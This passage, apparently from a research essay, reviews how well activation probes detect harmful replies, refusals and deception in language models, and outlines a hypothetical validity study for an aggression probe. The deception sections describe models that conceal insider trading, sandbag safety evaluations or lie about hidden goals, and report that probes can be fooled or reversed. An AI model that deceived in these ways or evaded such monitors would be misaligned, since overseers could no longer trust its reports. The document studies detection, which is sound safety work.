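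Some of the improvement also arose because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, such as apologies. In an audit of 135 replies that responded to harmful requests without using such a phrase, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The lack of a stock phrase is therefore a very poor indicator that a reply is harmful.

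### What the probe has to beat

Li and colleagues examined harmful replies more directly. Their audit covered four families of instruction-tuned models (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) in five scenarios. In each, they subtracted a comparison method's AUROC from the probes' AUROC, so a positive number means the probes did better. The averages below also include two base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

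| What the scenario varied | Probes' average lead | Agreement between judges (kappa) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether the request looked like a test** | +.385 | 1.00 | The comparison method was very weak |
| **Jailbreak templates** | +.003 | .83 | The labels for replies were all the same |
| **The model's persona** | +.204 | .72 | Reply length predicted the outcome |
| **Pressure to agree with the user** | −.241 | .44 | Judges disagreed about the replies |
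| **Mixing languages** | −.217 | .89 | Probes were close to chance |

The large lead in the first row is misleading because almost any probe would have beaten the comparison method, a list of 16 refusal patterns. The list's AUROC on the instruction-tuned models was between .31 and .49, which is worse than guessing.

Li and colleagues therefore also compared the probes with safety classifiers acting as judges. The probes had learned to detect harmful requests, and on that task they averaged .98, .018 better than the best single judge. At predicting the models' behaviour, they averaged .83, .010 worse than the best judge. The researchers chose the best judge and the best kind of probe after seeing the results, so neither gap is large enough to show that one method is better. The probes' drop from .98 to .83 is more informative, because it shows that they detected harmful requests almost perfectly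 but predicted what the models would do less well.

A mistake in another comparison shows how much a probe's apparent advantage depends on the comparator. Li and colleagues first interpreted a larger judge's scores in reverse, so the probe for one Qwen model appeared to beat the judge by .818 at detecting harmful requests. After they corrected the mistake, the lead was .030.

Reply length caused a different problem in the persona scenario, where a probe could score well just by predicting whether the model was about to write a long reply. On Llama, length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of .995, possibly because refusals are usually short. The probe reached .728. Length was less predictive on the other three models (.64 to .71), but the probe beat it only on Mistral.

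### Training on behaviour

In a follow-up study, Li and colleagues trained new probes to predict from the prompt alone whether the reply would be unsafe. They also fixed two faults in the first scenario of the original audit, where item numbers in the prompts were related to the labels and the same request could appear in both the training and test data. They tested the new probes on requests that weren't in the training data.

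On Llama, the AUROC was .983. To see how much of this could come from recognising harmful requests, consider a perfect request detector that gives every harmful request a score of 1 and every harmless one a score of 0. The test had 500 requests of each kind, and 49 of Llama's replies were unsafe. If all 49 were replies to harmful requests, each would score higher than the 500 replies to harmless requests and tie with the 451 safe replies to harmful ones. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC would be

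(500 + 451/2) / 951 ≈ .76.

The detector would reach .76 with no information about which harmful requests Llama would answer. Among harmful requests alone, it would reach only .50, because it would give them all the same score. The last column of this table is therefore the most important.

| Model | Unsafe replies in 1,000 | Perfect request detector (calculated) | Behaviour probe, all requests | Behaviour probe, harmful requests only |
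|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 49 | .76 | .983 | .973 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 42 | .76 | .889 | .850 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 174 | .80 | .899 | .810 |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 52 | .76 | .938 | .898 |

All four probes separated safe from unsafe outcomes among harmful requests, so they must have used something other than the fact that a request was harmful. This is good evidence that a probe trained on behaviour can predict behaviour. It doesn't validate a probe trained on requests, however accurate, because the two kinds of probe learned from different labels.

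Llama's .983 is the best of eight results. When the researchers presented the prompts as plain text instead of in the usual chat format, Llama's figure was .808 and Gemma's was .721. The models also gave different replies in that condition, so the drop isn't due only to the probes. The estimates are also imprecise because few replies were unsafe. Qwen's 95% interval, for example, runs from .807 to .947.

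The behaviour probes may also be predicting refusal rather than harm. They use activations at the last token before the reply, which Mishra and colleagues found reflect the model's decision. If most harmful requests led either to a plain refusal or to an unsafe answer, a probe that detected only refusal would predict harmful behaviour very well. A harder test would use only harmful requests that the model answers, and check whether the probe separates dangerous answers from sanitised ones. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

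They tested only new request probes, not the behaviour probes, on requests from another source. The request probes reached .873 to .886 on 800 prompts from a separate dataset, compared with .607 for a word-counting classifier. These results support using the request probes to screen requests, but they don't show that the behaviour probes would transfer.

In the original audit, an attacker who could alter the activations directly reversed the probes' rankings in all ten cases tested. Three ways of estimating how strongly a probe's direction affects the model disagreed in all four families.

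### Who decides that a reply is unsafe?

Language models supplied all the behaviour labels in these studies. In the follow-up, a reply counted as unsafe if at least three of four judge models labelled it unsafe. Voting reduces the effect of one judge's errors, but it doesn't help if the judges make the same error. For example, if they all labelled any long, detailed answer to an alarming request as unsafe, a probe could match their labels by predicting the answer's length.

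The judges agreed least about sycophancy, where the user pressures the model over several turns. The average kappa was .44, but two general-purpose models agreed well with each other (.80), while Llama Guard agreed with them at only .24 and .28. Llama Guard checks for listed hazards, and a model that gives in to a mistaken user may be doing something wrong without producing any of them. The judges were probably applying different definitions of "unsafe", and the kappa values don't establish which one was right.

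Kappa can also easily be low when unsafe replies are rare. In a sample of 200 of Llama's replies in this scenario, the judges' combined verdict was unsafe for only two, and the judges disagreed about six. They may therefore have agreed about nearly all the replies but seldom about which ones were unsafe. That disagreement would matter more for a probe, because it has to find the few unsafe replies.

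In the first scenario, all three pairs of judges had a kappa of exactly 1.00, but Li and colleagues describe this as degenerate and don't count it as independent agreement. They had also planned to have people check the sycophancy labels, but they couldn't recover the completed label sheets and withdrew the agreement figures. The .983 therefore measures how well a probe predicts the verdicts of judge models, and it is unknown how well the probe predicts people's verdicts.

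### Probes for deception

Researchers who build deception probes have a similar choice about what to detect. They could label a reply as deceptive because someone told the model to deceive, because the reply contradicts what the model believes, or because the model is trying to mislead somebody. These often occur together in experiments, but when a novelist asks for a liar's dialogue, the model has been told to deceive and is not trying to mislead anyone.

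The best-known probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how they work in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The training data consists of simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the fact. It doesn't use the last five tokens of each statement, so it usually has no information about how the statement ends.

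Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on quite different material, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probes transferred impressively from such simple training data, with AUROCs above .96. The team also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

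The training labels record an instruction to deceive rather than an actual deception, and the model never says anything false in this training data, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out. The paper also reports that, in a game where a model could lie, such probes didn't consistently rank its lies above its honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma model and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer.

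They then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten test datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of .689. The best single alternative gave .721, and choosing the best specific instructions for each dataset gave .797. The last figure is partly luck, because the researchers chose from 23 candidates using the test results. But some of the best matches make sense, such as the instructions about lying under pressure, which raised the AUROC from .374 to .697 on a dataset in which models face pressure to lie. "Deception" may therefore cover several properties that need separate probes, as "aggression" probably does.

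### Lying or playing a part

When researchers test probes on role-play, they must decide what the probes should detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters with false beliefs. They then tested whether existing probes could tell these answers from the true ones the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

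The main probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached an AUROC of .862 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues put the same instruction before both true and false answers, the AUROC fell to .438. A version trained on role-played scenarios fell less, from .941 to .819.

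Another test paired true answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. When the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROC for truth was .170 with the main probe and .393 with the role-play version, so both tended to rate the false answer as more honest. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give the wrong answer. Its AUROC was .976 on the characters' answers and 1.000 on this test.

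The new probe is better at detecting falsehood, but not necessarily deception. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false medical claim can hurt the reader whatever character makes it. In the everyday sense, though, an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, so a deception probe shouldn't flag the performance. Natarajan and colleagues report that earlier probes have also made the opposite error, flagging harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

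### Knowing falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by replacing "deception" with a narrower target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false. This definition doesn't require intent, and it excludes statements that are misleading but true. In most of the paper's 163,016 training transcripts, the earlier conversation establishes the facts, so a reader can tell whether the final answer is false.

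A model's beliefs are harder to identify when nothing in the conversation settles them. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might only have learned to give that answer. They trained 13 models to hide a belief and looked for evidence of it. One kind of model assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about the user into French, it used feminine forms, which suggests that the belief affected more than the answers it was trained to give.

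Probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly) of only .52 on these models, compared with .85 when a prompt told models to lie. The AUROC fell less, from .91 to .75, so a badly placed threshold explains part of the failure. A probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on answers to "did you lie?" kept more of its accuracy, at .65.

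Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in this setting with more varied training data and a probe that reads many layers and tokens. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, nothing in the text showed which one. The probe had an AUROC of .995 and caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate. This is strong evidence that the probe detects something about the model and not just about the text.

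Other deception probes can't support that interpretation. *AgentDecept* (2026) divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation, and reports an AUROC of .979 for falsification. A Gemini agent produced the test transcripts, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM, as it processed them. A high score therefore shows that GLM represents something about false statements in a transcript, but isn't evidence of what Gemini believed or intended. The AUROC also overstates how well the probe would work as an alarm, since at a false alarm rate of 1% it detected only 18.9% of the transcripts with falsification.

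## How should a harm label be tested before a probe is trained on it?

Faults in a harm label are easier to find before training a probe on it than after people have begun to rely on the probe's scores. Aggression is a good test case because psychologists have already worked out many of the distinctions that matter. The study described here is hypothetical, and its sample sizes and pass marks are judgement calls, but a small team could run it.

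### Writing the definition

The researcher begins by defining the harm, a step that Wallach and colleagues found machine learning practitioners tend to skip. For example, a message could be defined as aggressive if its sender uses it to hurt, frighten or exclude someone who would want to avoid that. This definition covers a polite threat, but not a news report about a stabbing, a question about poisons or friendly swearing. The researcher should also list what the study leaves out, such as fictional dialogue.

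Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and "harmlessness" is one of the review's examples. Where experts disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what it excludes as well as what it includes. If the concept has parts, they recommend measuring each one separately.

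### Six kinds of aggression and their near twins

Three forms of aggression (physical threat, insult and exclusion) and two functions (retaliation and gain) combine to give six categories. Each text is a short description of the situation, which makes the motive clear, followed by a message. Each aggressive message is paired with a non-aggressive version that follows the same description and keeps the topic, the emotion and most of the words.

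| Cell | Situation | Aggressive message | Near twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat, retaliation** | Lee has shoved Sam | "I'm furious. I'll push you down those stairs." | "I'm furious. You nearly pushed me down those stairs." |
| **Threat, gain** | Sam wants more room on a wall | "Move up or I'll push you off." | "Move up or I'll fall off." |
| **Insult, retaliation** | Lee has laughed at Sam's drawing | "That hurt. You're a talentless idiot." | "That hurt. I feel like a talentless idiot." |
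| **Insult, gain** | Sam and Lee both want to be captain | "Vote for me. Lee's too stupid to be captain." | "Vote for me. I'm not too stupid to be captain." |
| **Exclusion, retaliation** | Lee has told people Sam's secret | "After what you told them, nobody's allowed to sit with you." | "After what you told them, nobody's willing to sit with me." |
| **Exclusion, gain** | Sam wants Lee's notes | "Let me copy your notes or you're not coming on Saturday." | "Let me copy your notes if you're not coming on Saturday." |

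Even with these pairs, a probe could do well just by detecting who suffers, because in most of them somebody else suffers in the aggressive message and Sam suffers in the twin. Some twins should therefore be friendly warnings, such as "Move up or you'll fall off." The researcher should also balance the vocabulary of the aggressive messages and their twins, as Wu and Wei did.

Real aggression is often angry, so anger is useful evidence of it, but a probe can't use that evidence to distinguish between messages matched for emotion. It may therefore do worse on these pairs than on ordinary messages. The pairs test what the score means, and the researcher needs a separate sample of ordinary messages to find out how accurate the probe is in practice.

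### Hard cases and human ratings

The test also needs texts that look aggressive but aren't attempts to hurt anyone. A news report ("A man punched a bus driver on Friday, police said") describes violence, friendly swearing ("You lucky sod, congratulations!") contains a rude word, and an angry complaint ("You've lost my parcel three times and I'm furious") expresses anger. The test should also include polite threats, which are harmful but don't look aggressive, such as "Do lock up your bicycle. I'd hate it to have an accident before you pay me." Two hundred texts of each kind would be enough, and none of them should appear in the training data.

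Ten people then rate every test text without seeing its label. They answer separate questions about how hard the sender is trying to hurt, frighten or exclude someone, how angry the sender is, how rude the wording is and how violent the subject is. The first question measures aggression as defined, and the others measure things that a probe might detect instead. If the raters often see no difference in aggression between a message and its twin, the researcher should revise the definition or the texts before training a probe.

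### How many examples?

About 1,000 pairs per cell would be enough, with 700 for training and 300 for testing. Language models can draft the training pairs, but people should write the test pairs, so that learning a particular model's style doesn't raise a probe's score. With 300 test pairs, the margin of error on a probe's accuracy is at most 6 percentage points.

Whether 700 training pairs are enough depends on the size of the language model. For a probe that reads every layer and token, Wu and Wei found that the error (1 − AUROC) on their truth dataset approximately follows

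*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × 3,400/(3,400 + *D*√*N*),

where *D* is the number of labelled texts and *E*(*N*) is the error given earlier for a model with *N* billion parameters and plenty of labels, 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22). With 1,400 texts, the formula gives an AUROC of about .71 for a model with 7 billion parameters and .84 for one with 72 billion. Aggression may be easier to detect than falsehood, but a small model could still fail this study simply because its probe had too few examples. A simpler probe, which reads one layer at the last token, would suit a study of this size. On a model with 32 billion parameters, it beat the more complex one until there were about 9,100 labels.

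### Training on some cells and testing on others

The main comparison tests each cell with a probe trained on pairs that share neither its form nor its function. To test exclusion for gain, for example, the researcher trains a probe on threats and insults made in retaliation. The result is the share of test pairs in which the probe scores the aggressive message above the other message, so guessing would give 50%. The researcher also trains a separate probe on each cell's own training pairs. Each probe is trained on 1,400 texts, so none has the advantage of more data.

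Suppose the probe trained on exclusion for gain gets 84% of that cell's test pairs right. If the probe trained on retaliatory threats and insults gets 80% of the same pairs right, the model represents something that these kinds of aggression share. If it gets 52%, the probe has learned something specific to threats, insults or retaliation. A result of about 67% would fit the pattern in humans, who have a general tendency towards aggression that takes distinct forms.

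A general probe trained on all six cells could score well on each by learning six unrelated cues, so high scores wouldn't show that the cells have anything in common. The researcher can still compare it with the six separate probes to check whether a single score is accurate enough to use. If the general probe scores more than 5 points below the separate probes in several cells, the researcher should publish a score for each kind of aggression.

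Before running the tests, the researcher should write down which results would count against the label or a particular use of it, because it is too easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.

| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| **Most raters fail to pick out the aggressive twin in over a fifth of a cell's pairs** | The definition, as applied to that cell |
| **A probe trained on other cells keeps less than half of the advantage over guessing that the cell's own probe has** | One label for all six cells |
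| **With a threshold that catches 80% of the aggressive twins, the general probe flags over 20% of any kind of harmless hard case** | Reading the score as aggression |
| **With the same threshold, it misses over half of the polite threats** | Claims about aggression that isn't openly hostile |
| **Its scores correlate as highly with rated anger or rudeness as with rated aggression** | Reading the score as aggression |

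In the example, the cell's own probe beats guessing by 34 points, so the other probe would need at least 67% to pass.

People might see all six cells as the same sort of thing even if one language model represents them separately, so a failure to transfer between cells wouldn't show that the word "aggression" is incoherent. If transfer fails in the same way in several models but the raters agree about every cell, the label works for people but is a poor basis for a single probe. If the raters instead disagree about whether exclusion is aggressive, the researcher should probably give exclusion its own label.

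Passing all these tests would support reading the probe's score as a measure of aggression in a message. It wouldn't show that the model is about to write something aggressive, because the labels describe messages that people or other models wrote.

### Trying to prove the probe wrong

Correlations with the raters' answers don't show how large a difference should count, so someone has to judge. Coston's test of discriminant validity replaces that judgement with a statistical test. If an aggression score predicts swearing as well as it predicts aggression, it probably isn't measuring aggression in particular.

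For the aggression probe, the test would run as follows.

1. The researcher names a permissible outcome (most raters call the message aggressive) and a forbidden one (the message contains a swearword).
2. On texts set aside for the purpose, the researcher converts the probe's scores into probabilities of aggression, and separately into probabilities of swearing.
3. Each remaining text gets two losses. A common choice is log loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what turned out to be true.
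4. A signed-rank test, which takes account of the direction and relative size of each difference, checks whether the losses for swearing tend to be larger.

Suppose the probe gives an aggressive message with no swearword an 80% chance of being aggressive and a 40% chance of containing swearing. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for aggression and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for swearing. Because the loss is lower for aggression, this message counts in the probe's favour.

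The test assumes that the permissible outcome is closer to the intended target than the forbidden one. If the raters mistook rudeness for aggression, a probe for rudeness could pass. A probe that predicts swearing well can also pass, as long as it predicts aggression a little better. With thousands of texts, even a tiny difference would be enough, so the researcher should report its size.

In Coston's admissions example, a model predicted success at law school from admission test scores and earlier grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. For each student, the test ranked the losses for these three outcomes and for a forbidden one, either gender or race. Gender was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7% of students and the best for only 2.4%, so the model passed the test for gender. It failed the test for race, recorded as white or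 non-white, because race was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students.

The result for race is less clear than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A lopsided outcome is easier to predict than an even one, even after scores are converted into probabilities. A score with no information about race would become a constant 93% chance of being white, which gives an average loss of 0.25. For an outcome that splits people in half, as first-year grades did, an uninformative score has a loss of 0.69. Race could therefore have been the best predicted outcome for most students even if the model's score contained no information about race.

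Other figures do suggest that the score was related to race. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, was .89 for race and between .63 and .76 for the permissible outcomes. But a second model, trained to hide race, also failed, even though its correlation with race was only .10, compared with .39 for the first model, and was lower than its correlation with any permissible outcome. Coston suggests that the conversion can recover information about race that is hidden in raw scores, but the imbalance alone could produce the same result.

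The researcher can avoid this problem in the aggression study by making half of the test messages aggressive and putting a swearword in half of each group, aggressive and non-aggressive. If only a tenth of the messages contained a swearword, a score unrelated to swearing would have a loss of 0.33 for predicting it. A fairly good aggression probe with a loss of 0.40 for aggression could then fail the test even if its score were unrelated to swearing. The two messages in a pair also resemble each other, so the test should treat each pair as one observation.

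Anger and violent subject matter should also be forbidden outcomes, but each extra test makes it more likely that the probe will pass one by luck. Coston therefore requires stronger evidence when there are several tests. In an analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, the test for race gave *p* = .0255, which would have passed as a single test but missed the .025 threshold for the first of two tests.

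### A quicker check

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio needs only a table of correlations, and researchers can calculate it by hand. They divide the average correlation between measures of different constructs by the typical correlation between measures of the same construct. For aggression and profanity, it is

HTMT = *r*_AP / √(*r*_AA × *r*_PP),

where *r*_AP is the average correlation between an aggression measure and a profanity measure, and *r*_AA and *r*_PP are the average correlations among the measures of each construct. Values above .85, or by a looser standard .90, suggest that the measures don't distinguish the two constructs.

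In the first section's invented matrices for aggression and profanity, the four correlations between the constructs average .28 for the good pair of probes, which gives a ratio of .28/√(.65 × .75), or .40. For the bad pair, the ratio is .49/√(.38 × .45), or about 1.18. The ratio estimates a correlation, which can't exceed 1, so a value of 1.18 clearly indicates a problem. But the ratio alone doesn't show that most of the excess comes from the correlation of .84 between the two probes.

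*HTMT2* attributes the ratio's wide use to its good performance and simplicity, but Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, prove that the ratio is just a familiar correlation corrected for measurement error. Their simulations favour estimating that correlation by factor analysis. They also replace the single cut-off with bands for the upper limit of the estimate's 95% confidence interval. They treat a limit below .8 as no evidence of a problem, .8 to .9 as a marginal problem, .9 to 1 as a moderate one, and 1 or above as a severe one.

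A correlation cut-off cannot replace thinking about what the measures cover. Rönkkö and Cho describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works below. Their readings correlate at only about .45, though both measure temperature. A probe for mild insults and a probe for death threats could look distinct for the same reason, if each responds to only part of the same severity scale.

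### What benchmark makers do now

Few benchmarks come with much evidence of construct validity. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the papers offered some, but this could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured what users want. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with other benchmarks of similar things, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. 12.3% took all their test items from datasets that happened to be available.

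These percentages are approximate because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper was moderate (a chance-corrected average of .52). The review covered papers from major conferences up to 2024 and didn't examine contrast datasets for probes. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks it covered concerned alignment.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark makers, who should define what they are measuring, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the items in training, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The aggression study covers most of these, but its six cells aren't a representative sample of the aggression people write. Insults are surely more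 common than threats made for gain, so an average over the cells wouldn't estimate how well a probe works on a real forum.

The error analysis could be the most informative part because it shows what kinds of text the probe misclassifies as aggression. For example, most of its false alarms might be angry complaints.

### Does a filter need a coherent label?

A company that runs a forum could reasonably object that it doesn't need these tests. Its policy forbids threats, insults, spam and advertisements for fake medicines, which have little in common, and it wants a filter that removes what its moderators would remove. If the filter does that accurately, the company doesn't need to know whether "prohibited content" names one thing. It would then be a waste of money to have ten people each rate 4,400 texts, which would take about 370 hours in total at 30 seconds a rating.

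Psychometricians have made a similar argument. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2007 article by Lissitz and Samuelsen, who objected to treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity because they thought this undervalued tests that are simply useful. For example, a test that reliably predicts how students will do in a course may be valid for that purpose even if nobody can say what ability it measures.

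Salaudeen and colleagues argue that different claims need different evidence. They distinguish a criterion, which people can observe directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions is good evidence of performance on similar questions, weaker evidence of performance on science questions in general, and very weak evidence of general reasoning. The evidence needed for an aggression probe also depends on the claim made about it.

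| Claim about the probe | Type of claim | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| **It reproduces the moderators' decisions on this forum** | A criterion, measured directly | Accuracy on a representative sample of the forum's messages |
| **It predicts which messages users will report** | A different criterion | A close relation between its scores and later reports |
| **It measures how aggressive a message is** | A construct | Transfer between cells, agreement with raters, and separation from anger and rudeness |

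Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. A probe that confuses aggression with rudeness might work well as a filter for a forum that forbids both. They recommend matching the strength of the evidence to the harm a mistake could cause, so a filter that hides a few rude comments needs less evidence than one that reports people to the police.

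The company is right as long as its policy and the messages on its forum stay much the same. It should test the filter on a fresh sample of real messages, at the threshold it plans to use, and repeat the test from time to time, but it doesn't need the six cells or the twins.

The company's position weakens if the policy or the messages change. If the filter relies mostly on rude words, some users will learn what it removes and make the same threats politely, and the accuracy measured last year will no longer apply. The company could keep collecting new labels and retraining the filter, which may be cheaper than a validity study. But if it wants to use the filter on private messages or in another country before it has labels from there, it needs some reason to expect the filter to still work, such as evidence that the filter detects aggression in many forms.

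A researcher who uses a probe to explain a model can't rely on the company's argument. "The model refused because it recognised aggression" is a claim about what the probe's score represents, and a probe could predict refusals accurately for some other reason. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests one. In experiments on correctness, social bias and safety with four Qwen and Gemma models, directions that supposedly represented these concepts also reflected how concentrated the model's answers were before it replied. An "aggression" direction might likewise reflect how concentrated the model's answers are and still be accurate enough for a filter.

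Comparing models is also more demanding than filtering. If a probe flags 12% of one model's replies and 8% of another's, the first model may be more aggressive, or it may just swear more. Even with the same contrast dataset, a probe fitted to one model's activations may detect anger while one fitted to the other's detects threats. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, applying the same procedure to two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Such comparisons can also have legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have extra obligations.
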